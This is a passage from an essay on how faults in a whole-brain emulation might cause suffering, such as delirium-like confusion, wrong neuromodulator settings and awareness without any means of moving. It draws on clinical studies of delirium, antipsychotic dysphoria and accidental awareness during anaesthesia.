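Ligtenstein, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Do Triphasic waves and Non-Convulsive Status Epilepticus arise from similar mechanisms?*, simulated the effects of acute liver failure, which can raise ammonia levels tenfold. They made the model's neurons more excitable and, to represent a lack of energy, made its synapses recover more slowly after use. A moderate disturbance produced regular, slow discharges like those of many patients with encephalopathy, and a more severe one produced seizures. Slower recovery of inhibitory synapses made the discharges more frequent, while slower recovery of excitatory synapses made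 them less frequent.

An emulation can't run out of oxygen, but its synapses could have the wrong recovery times. Ligtenstein's results suggest that even if every synapse recovered too slowly, the effect would depend on whether excitation or inhibition was impaired more.

### Global errors in an emulation

Researchers have simulated wrong conduction delays and uniformly weakened connections, but only in models far too simple to become confused. The effects of accumulated rounding errors and of regions running at different speeds are inferred from related work.

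Wrong delays do most harm to fast rhythms. *Multi-modal and multi-model interrogation of large-scale functional brain networks* points out that 10 milliseconds is a quarter of a cycle for a beta rhythm of 25 cycles a second. For a delta wave of 2 cycles a second, it is only a fiftieth. Suppose that many regions send the same rhythm to one target, and that the model gets each delay wrong by a random amount. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the combined rhythm shrinks to a fraction

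$$A = e^{-(2\pi f \sigma)^2/2}$$

of its proper strength, where $f$ is the rhythm's frequency. With $\sigma$ at 10 milliseconds, 99 percent of a delta rhythm of 2 cycles a second survives, compared with 82 percent of an alpha rhythm of 10 and 29 percent of a beta rhythm of 25. This partly resembles the pattern in delirium, where beta declines the most. But slow waves also grow stronger in delirium, which this formula can't explain.

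*A computational roadmap to activity-dependent myelination* describes models in which variation in conduction delays suppresses oscillations as well as synchrony. In *Biophysical mechanism underlying compensatory preservation of neural synchrony over the adult lifespan*, slower conduction made simulated regions less synchronised, but strengthening all connections restored synchrony.

But realistic delay errors may be fairly harmless. In *Myelin dystrophy impairs signal transmission and working memory in a multiscale model*, realistic slowing had no effect on a simulated network in the prefrontal cortex, so the team used unrealistically long delays to show what slowing could do. Multiple sclerosis also slows signals by damaging the insulation around axons. *Mapping Brain Lesions to Conduction Delays* models this damage as longer delays and links larger lesion effects to weaker alpha rhythms.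 Yet most people with multiple sclerosis never become delirious from it. Delay errors alone would probably have to be very large to cause delirium in an emulation.

A uniform scaling error makes every connection too weak or too strong by the same proportion. *Modeling functional resting-state brain networks through neural message passing on the human connectome* (2019) weakened every connection between simulated regions by 20 percent to imitate Alzheimer's disease. Readjusting one overall setting would cancel this change exactly, so a uniform error would be among the easiest to repair. In a spiking network like Brunel's, weakening all connections equally leaves the ratio of inhibition to excitation unchanged, so it wouldn't cause runaway activity by itself, but regions would influence one another less. If Sanders is right, a moderate reduction might cause delirium, and a large one might abolish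 consciousness.

Rounding errors accumulate because a computer stores each number with limited precision. If the errors are random, they act like a little extra noise, which brains tolerate well. A systematic error is more dangerous. For example, one common 16-bit format can store voltages between −64 and −128 millivolts only in steps of 0.0625 millivolts. Suppose a neuron is at −65 millivolts, its resting voltage is −70 and its leak time is 20 milliseconds. In a time step of 0.1 milliseconds, its voltage should fall by 0.025 millivolts, but the computer rounds the result back to −65. Small inputs that should fade would then build up in every neuron.

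The size of the time step also affects a simulation's results. In *Metastable oscillatory modes emerge from synchronization in the brain spacetime connectome*, a simulation with delays between brain regions gave stable results only with steps of 0.1 milliseconds or less.

If one region runs 10 percent slower than the rest, its 10-cycle rhythm becomes a 9-cycle rhythm and falls a full cycle behind every second, unless signals from other regions pull it back into step. In a simple model of two linked rhythms, the phase difference $\phi$ changes as

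$$\frac{d\phi}{dt} = \Delta\omega - K \sin\phi$$

where $\Delta\omega$ is the difference between the rhythms' natural speeds and $K$ is the strength of the link. The rhythms can stay in step only if $\Delta\omega$ is no greater than $K$. A small difference in speed might therefore do little harm, while a slightly larger one could suddenly break their coordination.

An emulation would probably lose a particular skill if one region ran slowly, but general confusion is more likely if many regions ran at different speeds. Most simulators prevent this mismatch by making every processor finish a time step before any of them starts the next. The closest human example is cooling, which slows neurons. In 2016 Michael Long and colleagues cooled small patches of cortex in people awake during brain surgery. Cooling Broca's area, a region involved in speech, changed the timing of their words, and cooling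 the motor cortex for speech blurred their pronunciation. *Differential temperature sensitivity of synaptic and firing processes in a neural mass model* simulates how cooling affects epileptic discharges. The comparison with a slow emulation is imperfect because cooling also changes the strength of signals.

### What patients remember

Many people who remember being delirious say it was very distressing. In *The delirium experience*, Breitbart, Gibson and Tremblay (2002) studied 154 people with cancer who became delirious in hospital. The researchers asked the 101 who fully recovered whether they remembered the episode and, if so, how distressing it had been, from 0 to 4. Fifty-four remembered it and rated their distress 3.2 on average. People with hypoactive delirium were just as distressed as those with hyperactive delirium. Delusions were the strongest predictor of distress, and people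 who had them had about eight times the odds of being distressed.

This is good evidence that a quiet patient may be suffering. It doesn't show that all delirium is this bad, because the score covers only about half of the patients who recovered. People with severe delirium were less likely to remember it, so the average mostly describes milder cases.

For *The subjective experiences of patients recovering from delirium in acute geriatric care*, Tietgen, Behnen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 77 people with an average age of 82. Two thirds said they had mainly felt afraid or anxious, and 60 percent had seen things that weren't there. One thought the hospital was fake and the staff were murderers. But about a third also recalled bizarre or even funny moments. One patient watched a large tadpole come in with the rain and eat the plants, and another was kept busy by sums that filled the room.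 Only six of the 77 had hypoactive delirium, so the study provides little evidence about quiet patients.

Some memories are upsetting for months. Ten of the 29 people Tietgen's team contacted again after three months were still distressed or feared another episode. *Wanting to Forget* reports that between 25 and 73 percent of people remember delusions or hallucinations after a critical illness, often with themes of persecution. Some of these memories distort real events. *Cognitive therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder following critical illness and intensive care unit admission* gives the example of patients who remember a medical procedure as a nurse trying to kill them.

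Whether delirium itself leads to post-traumatic stress disorder is less clear. In *Intrusive memories of hallucinations and delusions after intensive care*, Wade, Brewin and Weinman followed 157 patients. Almost half had unwanted memories of intensive care before they left hospital, and more than half of these memories included hallucinations. But *Symptoms of Posttraumatic Stress after Intensive Care Delirium* found no link between delirium and later symptoms of the disorder, which affected 8 percent of previously delirious patients after two months. Patients who remembered delusions were more anxious at two months, so the content of the experience may matter more than the diagnosis.

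An emulation with fixed synapses, which can't form lasting memories, would be spared this aftermath but not the distress during the fault.

### Forgotten distress

As with seizures, people may forget delirium that distressed them, so the best evidence comes from assessing them at the time. *Validation of the 4AT* repeatedly assessed older hospital patients. They were distressed in 63 percent of the 343 assessments made during delirium, and moderately or severely distressed in 26 percent. After recovery, they were distressed in seven of 28 assessments, and never more than mildly.

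For faults that affect the whole brain, these figures are a reasonable starting point for $p_u$, the chance that a faulty state is unpleasant if it is conscious. They suggest that some distress is more likely than not, but that severe distress is not the usual result. They could be too high for an emulation, because the patients were also old, ill and in hospital, or too low, because a very confused or drowsy person may be unable to show or describe distress.

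Memory can also be patchy rather than absent. In Wade and colleagues' study, the 45 percent of patients who remembered little of intensive care were more likely to have unwanted memories of it soon afterwards. A patient may be unable to describe the week but still recall one terrifying scene.

### How much of the fear comes from the hospital

Delirious patients in hospital have many reasons to be afraid. Strangers come in at night with needles, breathing may be difficult, and staff may prevent patients from leaving. The three patients in Tietgen's group whom staff had physically restrained described massive fear and anger. Much of the terror may come from patients trying, while confused, to explain real pain and restraint.

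An emulation in a quiet virtual room, with a comfortable virtual body, would have fewer such things to misinterpret. But its real situation might still frighten it. It might correctly suspect that strangers were experimenting on its brain, and not remember that the original person had agreed to this. A confused mouse emulation couldn't suspect this, but it could still be afraid of an unfamiliar place.

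Some of Tietgen's patients found it helpful to see the date on a menu or have staff tell them where they were. An emulation could have a similar message permanently in view, because it might forget a single explanation within seconds.

### Delirium and dreaming

Ordinary dreams show that incoherent experience needn't be unpleasant. A dreamer may seem to be in two places at once, or talk to someone who died years ago, and notice nothing odd. In 2001 Roar Fosse and colleagues collected reports from nine people who had just woken from rapid eye movement sleep, and joy or elation was the most common emotion. The dreamlike stage in the story of Emma, the emulation that becomes coherent only gradually, might therefore be pleasant.

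Dreams in intensive care are much worse. In *Dream Experiences During Intensive Care Unit Stay* (2025), Van der Hoeven, Fronczek and colleagues questioned 80 former patients, usually about nine months after they left. Of the 63 who remembered dreams, 49 percent had negative feelings about them, 11 percent had positive feelings, and the rest had mixed or neutral ones. Nearly half described dreams of helplessness. Three had dreamed of being trapped in water, and one of them thought his breathing difficulties might explain it.

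The team asked for the dreams people remembered best, so nightmares were probably overrepresented. Many of the patients had also been delirious, and more than half of those who reported hallucinations couldn't reliably tell them from dreams. Even so, the contrast with ordinary dreams suggests that the emotional tone of an incoherent experience depends in large part on the person's body and surroundings.

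This makes the signals from an emulation's virtual body especially important. If those signals are comfortable, general confusion might be no worse than a strange dream. If the global error that causes the confusion also makes the emulation feel breathless or activates its fear circuits, the experience could be more like a nightmare. People usually wake from nightmares within minutes, but delirium lasted eight days on average in Tietgen and colleagues' patients.

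## Wrong neuromodulator settings and drug-induced distress

Some drugs make people miserable without making them confused. Many of them act on neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin. The builders of an emulation will have to infer how strongly these chemicals act, because a connectome doesn't record it. A wrong setting could cause similar misery in an emulation, and it wouldn't wear off as a drug does.

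### What a wiring map leaves out

At an ordinary synapse, one neuron affects another within milliseconds. A neuromodulator can drift well beyond the cell that released it and change any neuron that has the right receptors, and the change can last seconds, minutes or even hours. Some modulators arrive in the blood or come from cells that form no clear synapses, so electron microscope images don't show which neurons they reach.

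To work out a modulator's effect on a neuron, a modeller needs to know how much of the chemical surrounds it and which receptors it has. In the simplest case, the chemical occupies a fraction of the receptors equal to

$$\theta = \frac{C}{C + K}$$

where $C$ is its concentration and $K$ is the concentration that fills half of them. If $C$ equals $K$, then $\theta$ is 50 percent. A modeller who set $C$ three times too high would get 75 percent. The type of receptor matters just as much, since dopamine makes some neurons easier to excite and others harder.

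Shiu's fly model gives each neuron a single sign, excitatory or inhibitory, so it can't represent a chemical that excites some targets and inhibits others. Eon Systems, which used that model for its virtual fly, acknowledges that a living fly responds differently to the same stimulus depending on whether it is hungry, aroused or about to lay eggs.

The neuroscientist Cornelia Bargmann argued in *Beyond the connectome* (2012) that every wiring map contains several circuits, some active and some latent at any given time. In the worm *C. elegans*, two sensory neurons called ADL detect a chemical that other worms release. Their chemical synapses drive the worm away from it, while their gap junctions with a neuron called RMG encourage the worm to join the others. The wiring for both responses is always present, but the worm stops gathering when a particular neuropeptide receptor quietens RMG.

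In the circuit of roughly 27 neurons that controls a crab's stomach, modulators can affect every neuron and synapse, and can silence a connection that is visible in the anatomy. A person's mood can also change completely in an hour while nearly all their synapses stay where they were, so you can't tell the person's mood from a map of those synapses.

Fitting a model to recordings could lock in a mood as well as wakefulness. Researchers often record from mice whose heads are clamped under a microscope. If a mouse was frightened during the recording, the fitted parameters might reflect its fear, and an emulation that couldn't change those parameters could stay frightened.

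### Neuromodulation as a change of gain

A common way to put a modulator into a model is to change a neuron's gain, which is how steeply its firing rises with its input. Deco, Cruzat and colleagues (2018), in *Whole-Brain Multimodal Neuroimaging Model Using Serotonin Receptor Maps*, used this curve for the excitatory neurons in each brain region:

$$r = \frac{a x}{1 - e^{-0.16\,a x}}, \qquad x = 310\,(I - 0.403), \qquad a = 1 + s\,d$$

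Here $I$ is the input current in nanoamps, $r$ is the firing rate in spikes per second and $a$ is the gain relative to normal. The gain depends on $s$, the strength of the drug's effect, and $d$, the density of receptors in the region, which is 1 where receptors are densest. If $s$ is 0.2, the gain in that region is 1.2. The table shows how this gain affects the firing rate, and how halving the gain does.

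| Input (nanoamps) | Gain 0.5 | Gain 1 | Gain 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.376 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.403 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 0.450 | 10.6 | 16.1 | 18.6 |
| 0.500 | 16.5 | 30.3 | 36.2 |

A higher gain makes the neurons quieter when input is weak and more active when it is strong, and a lower gain does the reverse. The strongest input in the table normally produces ten times as much firing as the weakest, but less than four times as much when the gain is halved. In a circuit that registers how good or bad things are, this smaller difference might make everything feel much the same.

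The resting rate in Deco's model is about 3 spikes a second. A gain of 1.2 would lower this only to 2.5, so a developer who tested an emulation only at rest could easily miss the error.

### A model of LSD

Deco and colleagues used this curve to simulate the effects of LSD. Their model had 90 brain regions, with connections estimated from scans of white matter. The densities of the serotonin 2A receptor, which LSD activates, came from an atlas based on scans of 210 healthy people. They first set $s$ to zero and adjusted the overall strength of the connections until the model's activity resembled brain scans of people who had taken a placebo. They then changed only $s$, and the model best matched scans of people on LSD when $s$ was about 0.2, judging by how coordination between regions varied over time.

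The location of the receptors mattered. When the team shuffled the densities among the regions 200 times, the match became worse, and worse still when every region had the same density. Maps of three other serotonin receptors and of the molecule that clears serotonin away also gave a worse match, though *From neurotransmitters to networks* points out that one of those receptors, 1A, did nearly as well as 2A.

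A human experiment gives stronger evidence that a single receptor is responsible. In *Changes in global and thalamic brain connectivity in LSD-induced altered states*, 24 healthy volunteers took 100 micrograms of LSD, with and without ketanserin, a drug that blocks the 2A receptor. Ketanserin completely removed LSD's effects on their experience and brain activity.

So if Deco's model is roughly right, a change of 20 percent or less in one property of neurons can profoundly alter experience while the wiring stays the same. LSD can cause bliss or terror, and the model reproduces patterns in brain scans that both might share, so it doesn't show whether the experience is good or bad. *Transcriptomics-informed large-scale cortical model captures topography of pharmacological neuroimaging effects of LSD* fitted a model based on maps of gene activity to individuals. The fitted model captured differences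 related to how altered their consciousness was, which is not a measure of distress.

### Dopamine blockers in healthy people

Antipsychotic drugs are better evidence that one wrong setting can cause misery. Most block dopamine receptors, and a common side effect is akathisia, an inner restlessness with a strong urge to move. The drugs can also cause dysphoria, an unpleasant mood that may include anxiety or despair. Patients often have other reasons to feel bad, so the clearest results come from healthy volunteers.

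In *Antipsychotic Drug-Induced Dysphoria*, King, Burke and Lucas (1995) gave 51 volunteers 5 mg of haloperidol. Twenty (39 percent) became dysphoric, typically saying they had to get out or go home. Far fewer seemed to have akathisia. The team injected ten of the dysphoric volunteers with procyclidine, which blocks acetylcholine, and nine recovered. Two of the nine were euphoric, and one asked where to get more. All 51 knew they might feel side effects and none took a placebo, so expectation may explain some of the complaints.

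*Immediate Effects of Droperidol* (Healy and Farquhar, 1998) reports a better comparison. Volunteers, mostly hospital staff and university researchers, took droperidol (another dopamine blocker), the sedative lorazepam or a placebo without knowing which. All 20 who took 5 mg of droperidol became restless, and 11 became dysphoric. One was in tears within an hour. Two felt suicidal soon after taking the drug, and another two did over the following days. Some found it too difficult to get a sandwich from a machine, and worried that everything would always be that hard. The only unpleasant reaction in the other groups was sedation from lorazepam.

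The restlessness lasted at least until that evening in everyone and more than three days in a few, but all had recovered within a week. Five took procyclidine and found that it didn't help much, which makes King's results look less general.

In *Impact of haloperidol, a dopamine D2 antagonist, on cognition and mood* (2006), 59 healthy people took 1, 3 or 5 mg of haloperidol or a placebo. The drug made them less contented and less able to sustain attention. Its overall effects on mood and thinking grew with the dose and were greatest after four hours. Volunteers who took a different drug, which stops the body making dopamine, also felt less happy and more tired until it wore off. This suggests that weaker dopamine signalling is enough to lower mood, although that drug also reduces noradrenaline, which may have contributed.

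In 1997, however, J. H. Williams and colleagues reported that an injection of haloperidol had clear objective effects on healthy volunteers but no subjective ones.

### How many receptors a drug has to block

Brain scans can measure what share of the dopamine D2 receptors a drug occupies. In a six-week trial, 24 young people with schizophrenia took low daily doses of haloperidol (2.5 mg) or olanzapine (7.5 mg), and 19 of them provided usable data. The six with 60 to 70 percent of D2 receptors occupied in the striatum, a deep brain region involved in movement and motivation, reported greater well-being than the other 13. Among those 13, the five above 70 percent did particularly badly.

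If that pattern is right, a fairly small change in signalling can greatly change how a person feels. But the groups were tiny, and the best level of receptor blockade for someone with psychosis is not the best for everyone, since healthy people feel fine with none.

*Dopamine D2 Receptor Blockade in Schizophrenia* also links higher occupancy to depressive symptoms in 18 patients on older antipsychotics. Among 12 patients taking risperidone or olanzapine, those with more receptors occupied in the striatum and temporal cortex reported lower well-being (correlations of −0.66 and −0.76, respectively). These are correlations in small groups, and doctors may give higher doses to patients who already feel worse.

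*An open-label, positron emission tomography study of the striatal D2/D3 receptor occupancy* reports an apparent exception. In the study, 15 healthy people took single doses of brexpiprazole. The highest doses occupied 77 to 88 percent of the receptors, yet the researchers saw no notable side effects in the few people who took them. A good explanation is that brexpiprazole weakly activates the receptors as well as keeping dopamine out, so some signal remains. For an emulation, the total signal that reaches the neurons probably matters more than whether the model represents each receptor correctly.

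### Kappa-opioid drugs and withdrawal

Drugs that activate the kappa-opioid receptor can cause distress, whereas morphine, which acts mainly on the related mu-opioid receptor, usually relieves it. In 1986 Andreas Pfeiffer and colleagues reported that one kappa-activating drug put volunteers in an unpleasant mood and distorted their perceptions, and that these effects grew with the dose. Naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, counteracted them. The drug's mirror-image molecule, which doesn't activate opioid receptors, had no such effects.

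A modeller who confused the two receptors might therefore cause misery where there should be relief. But kappa drugs aren't unpleasant for everyone. Some people smoke the plant *Salvia divinorum*, whose active ingredient works through the kappa receptor, for its hallucinations.

Withdrawal shows that a missing chemical can be as bad as a wrong one. When someone takes opioids for weeks, neurons that the drug suppresses become more excitable to compensate. If the person then stops taking the drug, these neurons fire too much. Heroin withdrawal usually begins within a day of the last dose and causes anxiety, aches, sweating and vomiting. Most of the symptoms pass within about ten days, and another opioid dose relieves them quickly.

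An emulation could start in withdrawal and stay there. If the original person took opioids every day, the scan would capture a brain that had adapted to them. Unless the builders also simulated the drug, the emulation would have the adaptation without the drug, and if its parameters were fixed, it could never readjust. Antidepressants, sedatives and coffee can cause the same problem, often in a milder form. Researchers could avoid it by choosing volunteers who take no such drugs, or by including the drug's effect in the model.

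Leaving out the brain's own opioids would probably be less serious. An ordinary dose of naloxone blocks their effects, and most healthy people who haven't been taking opioids barely notice it.

### Depression at the flick of a switch

In 1999 Boulos-Paul Bejjani and colleagues described a case of depression caused by an electrode. The patient was a 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease and no history of depression. Surgeons had implanted electrodes to treat her movement problems, and one contact lay in the left substantia nigra, a midbrain region that contains many dopamine neurons. Seconds after her doctors switched it on, she began to cry and said that she no longer wanted to live. Her despair lifted within 90 seconds after they switched it off, and she then laughed and joked for a few minutes.

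Her despair seems to have been as deep as that of many patients with major depression, but Psychiatric Times notes that she did not meet the criteria because her symptoms lasted less than ten minutes. The doctors could reproduce the reaction, so it wasn't a coincidence. The current may have affected nearby fibres and other types of neuron as well as dopamine cells, so the case doesn't show which chemical was responsible.

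Stimulation has changed other patients' moods more slowly. *Acute Depression and Suicidal Attempt Following Lowering the Frequency of Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a man whose neurologist lowered his stimulator's frequency from 185 to 60 pulses a second. He became acutely depressed within 24 hours and took an overdose of sleeping pills. He improved over the few days after the neurologist raised the frequency again. He was already seeing a psychiatrist, and hospital care may have helped him too, so this is weaker evidence than Bejjani's case.

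### Settings that calm, blunt or please

Many changes to neuromodulators don't cause distress. Sedation affected 36 of King's 51 volunteers and was much more common than dysphoria. *Negative Signs and Symptoms Secondary to Antipsychotics* starts from the clinical observation that these drugs can blunt emotion and reduce drive. An emulation in that state might not care about anything, including its own condition.

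Other changes feel good. Amphetamine raises dopamine and often causes euphoria, and some people become elated when doctors stimulate the subthalamic nucleus, a few millimetres from where Bejjani's patient became depressed. Even the same drug can have opposite effects. Reserpine depletes dopamine, noradrenaline and serotonin. According to Healy and Farquhar, doctors in the 1950s reported depression and suicidal behaviour in people taking it for high blood pressure. Yet in a controlled trial published in 1955, it helped people who were anxious and depressed.

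Healy and Farquhar suggest that an abrupt change in these chemicals, rather than a low level of them, may cause the restlessness and dysphoria. An emulation would be vulnerable to this because the wrong settings would take effect as soon as it started running.

Between 39 and 55 percent of the volunteers became dysphoric in the two studies of 5 mg doses, but dopamine blockers are well known for this side effect. A random error in a random modulator would probably cause distress less often, so these figures don't give a reliable overall probability of distress.

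### Moderate and large errors

The haloperidol doses suggest that a larger error is worse up to a point, but beyond that the person or animal may stop functioning. In 1995 Qun-Yong Zhou and Richard Palmiter described mice that couldn't make dopamine. They moved and ate so little that they died within about four weeks of birth unless they received levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine. Nobody knows whether the untreated mice were miserable or indifferent, but a mouse that doesn't seek food has lost much of its motivation.

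Losing several modulators at once could affect consciousness. In the 1980s Case Vanderwolf found that blocking both acetylcholine and serotonin in rats left the cortex producing large, slow waves even while the rats moved. An emulation with no modulators might be similarly inert, with too little arousal to suffer much.

The effect of leaving out a neuromodulator depends on how the model represents it. In Deco's equation, setting the drug's effect to zero leaves the gain at its normal value of 1, because the other parameters already include the normal chemistry. Such a model can omit neuromodulators and still run as though awake. A model that calculates each chemical's effect separately is more likely to become inert if the chemicals are missing.

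For dopamine, the most dangerous error is probably about as large as the effect of a strong dose of haloperidol. Such an error is large enough to make effort exhausting and stillness unbearable, but too small to remove the capacity to be distressed by this. The evidence of such a pattern is weaker for other neuromodulators. For kappa receptors in particular, there is little reason to think a larger error would cause less suffering, at least until it disrupted consciousness.

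### Misery in an emulation that works

These faults would be easy to miss because they can leave most abilities intact. Only six of Healy and Farquhar's 20 volunteers were visibly restless during the tests, and only two reported discomfort. The other 18 said later that they had felt restless, impatient or dysphoric even while denying it. Some hadn't wanted to seem taken in by what might be a placebo, and others couldn't believe that a small dose of a common drug could have such an effect. Some of the volunteers seemed unusually calm that day to the people they lived with, but were "internally seething".

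Psychiatrists have made a similar mistake. *Relationship between subjective well-being and aripiprazole* says that they long ignored patients' complaints of dysphoria and concentrated on more tangible side effects, such as problems with movement. A treatment that removes the visible signs may also leave the distress. In 1985 Donald Jasinski and colleagues found that clonidine, a drug for opioid withdrawal, reduced the physical signs more than the discomfort.

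An emulation might also blame itself for its distress. About half of the dysphoric volunteers thought the experience revealed something about them, although they knew the drug had triggered it. An emulation that didn't know the setting was wrong would have even more reason to think so, and might describe its despair as a personal failing rather than a technical fault.

Healy and Farquhar learned most of this from interviews in the following weeks. If an emulation can't form lasting memories, developers would have to ask about restlessness and mood during the run, and make clear that complaints were welcome. They should ask both during tasks and at rest, because some volunteers found the detached feeling quite tolerable in bed and felt bad only when they had to perform. Testing an emulation's abilities could therefore distress it, and developers could miss this if it did well on the test.

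Wrong settings are at least easy to reverse. Developers could change one setting at a time, run the emulation for a simulated minute on each value, and ask it which felt better. The runs would need to be short and follow one another without a restart, so that the emulation could remember the earlier feeling. A mouse emulation couldn't answer, but developers could give it a virtual lever that switched between the settings and see which one it chose. If the fault had removed its drive to press the lever, they couldn't infer anything from its failure to do so.

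## Awareness without any means of movement

Asking an emulation how it feels, or giving it a lever to press, works only if its commands to move reach a body. If they don't, an emulation could be awake but appear inactive to its developers. Something similar occasionally happens to people during surgery. Anaesthetists often combine a drug that removes consciousness with a muscle relaxant, which keeps the patient still by blocking signals from nerves to muscles but does not affect consciousness. If the first drug runs out or its dose is too low, the patient wakes up unable to move, speak or breathe unaided.

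In the 1940s some doctors suspected that muscle relaxants dulled the mind as well as paralysing the body. Scott Smith, an anaesthetist in Utah, let his colleagues test this on him. In an experiment published in 1947, they gave him more than enough d-tubocurarine to stop him breathing, and pumped air into his lungs. He answered questions with whatever muscles still worked, and after he recovered he could describe what had happened while he was completely paralysed. He knew exactly what was going on and trusted the people around him, yet he had traumatic feelings of choking and breathlessness, as Pandit (2025) recounts in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*. Few people have repeated the experiment. In *Awake Total Neuromuscular Blockade as Experienced by Anesthesiologist Volunteers*, Schuller, Voss and Barry (2024) point out that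 researchers have done too little work on what this paralysis feels like, although doctors have used the drugs for more than 70 years.

### Waking up during surgery

The largest study of awareness under general anaesthesia is the UK's fifth National Audit Project (NAP5), which collected patients' reports of it. Cook and Pandit, in *Report and findings of the 5th National Audit Project*, estimate one report for every 8,200 anaesthetics that included a muscle relaxant and one for every 135,900 that did not. The second figure rests on only 11 cases, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

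Muscle relaxants could produce this gap without waking anyone. A patient who hasn't been given a relaxant will often twitch or grimace when starting to wake, and the anaesthetist then gives more anaesthetic. Paralysis removes that warning, and it would do the same in an emulation, where an unexpected movement or cry might be the first sign of trouble.

In another chapter of the audit, Pandit, Wang and Andrade describe the 141 patients whose accounts a panel judged at least possibly genuine. Forty-two percent had been unable to move, 41 percent unable to communicate, and 18 percent had felt pain. About half were distressed at the time. Of those distressed, 67 percent were upset mainly by the paralysis, while only 11 percent complained of pain but not paralysis. Two patients thought they had died. Another patient felt no pain and didn't notice being paralysed, but was severely distressed at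 "being alive only in the head", and later developed post-traumatic stress disorder.

The panel judged that 41 percent of the 141 patients had suffered moderate or severe lasting harm. Such harm was far more common among patients who had been distressed at the time (55 of 70) than among those who had not (2 of 68). But NAP5 relied on patients to come forward, and someone with nightmares has more reason to do so than someone who briefly overheard the surgeons. The 41 percent figure therefore shouldn't be applied to everyone who wakes.

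Short episodes could be as bad as long ones. The median episode lasted three minutes for distressed patients and one minute for the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. So keeping a test run to one simulated minute wouldn't prevent this kind of distress, though it would limit how long the distress lasted.

### Commands without results

Pandit's theory of why paralysis is so upsetting builds on the work of the anatomist Ray Guillery. In this theory, lower parts of the brain start many movements by themselves and send the cortex a copy of each command. Sensory signals then indicate what the body did. If they match the copy, the cortex doesn't need to respond. If nothing moved, the mismatch rouses the cortex, which sends stronger commands that also fail. A patient who would have slept through a twitch might therefore wake if paralysis prevents it.

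Spinal anaesthesia fits this theory. It blocks both the commands to the legs and the sensations from them, so there is no mismatch, and patients are usually comfortable and a little drowsy. However, Pandit concedes that he fitted the theory to known facts and that it doesn't yet make a testable prediction. Patients having a spinal anaesthetic also know that their legs will stop working.

An experiment on the hand gives the idea some independent support. In 2006, Simon Gandevia and colleagues reported that volunteers whose hands had been paralysed and numbed felt their wrists move when they tried to bend them, although the wrists stayed still. The motor command alone was enough to create a feeling of movement when no sensation contradicted it.

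An emulation with no outputs and no bodily senses might likewise feel its arms move when it tried to move them. One with a working sense of touch and position, in a virtual body that never moved, would feel paralyzed. If developers can't repair the outputs quickly, they might do better to cut off the sensations from the limbs too. The emulation would still be unable to call for help, and it would soon notice that nobody answered its attempts.

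### Answering with one free hand

NAP5 counts only people who remember waking during surgery. Anaesthetists can use the isolated forearm technique to find out who is conscious during the operation. They inflate a cuff around one arm before injecting the muscle relaxant, so that the drug doesn't reach that hand. Then they ask the patient to squeeze with it.

For *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017), Robert Sanders and colleagues asked 260 adults at six sites to squeeze a hand just after the anaesthetist had put a breathing tube down the throat. Twelve did. Five of the 12, or about 2 percent of all the patients, squeezed again when asked to do so if they were in pain. The team questioned 253 of the 260 after surgery, and none remembered anything.

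Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues (2022), in *Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults*, found a higher rate in people aged 18 to 40. Thirty-seven of 338 responded, and women did so about twice as often as men. The figures depend heavily on how researchers look for awareness:

| Method | Rate of awareness |
|---|---|
| Hand squeeze after intubation, ages 18–40 | 1 in 9 |
| Hand squeeze after intubation, all adults | 1 in 22 |
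| Structured interviews after surgery | 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Reports to NAP5 | 1 in 19,600 |

Memory explains much of the gap between how many patients squeeze a hand during surgery and how many later recall being awake. Graham (2017) notes that anaesthetics block memory at lower doses than they block consciousness. Pandit, Wang and Andrade describe volunteers under light sedation who could hold a conversation and recognise a word from a few minutes earlier, but couldn't recall it afterwards. Some memories also surface late. In a review of 271 published cases, 37 percent came to light more than a week after surgery. Interviews also find more cases than NAP5, probably because many people never mention the experience unless asked, either because it was trivial or because they can't bear to talk about it.

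A squeeze may also mean less than it seems to. Lennertz's team also read patients a nonsense sentence. Thirteen people responded to the command but not to the nonsense, while four did the reverse, so some squeezes may have been reactions to a voice. Pandit adds that patients with a free hand rarely move it until someone tells them to, whereas a person who was wide awake and in agony would surely wave.

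Still, some patients in earlier studies followed complex conditional instructions, which is hard to do by reflex. Most responders are probably aware, if only dimly, and a few are in pain. Only five people signalled pain, too few to show how bad it usually is. As with seizures and delirium, people who remember nothing may still have suffered at the time.

### Imagining tennis

Some people with severe brain injuries can't move even a hand. In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned the brain of a 23-year-old woman five months after an accident had left her in what doctors considered a vegetative state. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes how they asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. Each task produced brain activity like that of healthy volunteers.

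The two tasks suit this purpose because imagining tennis engages brain areas that plan movement, while imagining a walk through one's home engages different areas, used for navigation. Patients typically imagine for about half a minute, rest for as long, and repeat this several times. A brain that only processes language might respond briefly to the word "tennis", but keeping up the activity and then stopping on request takes understanding and sustained attention. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* therefore distinguishes people who follow commands this way from those whose brains process speech without evidence of awareness.

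*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) combined results from six centres. Of 241 patients who didn't visibly follow commands, 60 (25 percent) responded to commands on a brain scan or EEG. Doctors had already classed about half of those 60 as minimally conscious. The published percentages imply that roughly 28 of 140 patients diagnosed as being in a coma or vegetative state responded, or one in five. That is slightly below the quarter that *Can she hear me?* gives as an upper figure for unresponsive patients.

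The tests miss many conscious people. Of 112 patients who could follow commands at the bedside, only 43 passed. If the tests missed covertly aware patients just as often, about 65 percent of the 241 would be covertly aware ($0.25/0.38$). This estimate is speculative, because patients who can't respond at the bedside may differ in other ways. The scan and EEG results agreed little better than chance, and the share of patients who passed ranged from 2 to 45 percent between centres. The centres used different tasks and saw different patients, so the average of 25 percent may not hold elsewhere.

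Passing the test is almost no evidence of how the person feels, but a few patients have answered questions. In 2010 Martin Monti and colleagues reported that one man could answer yes by imagining tennis and no by imagining his home, and that he got five of six factual questions right. In 2012 Scott Routley, a Canadian whom doctors had considered vegetative for more than a decade, answered in a scanner that he wasn't in pain.

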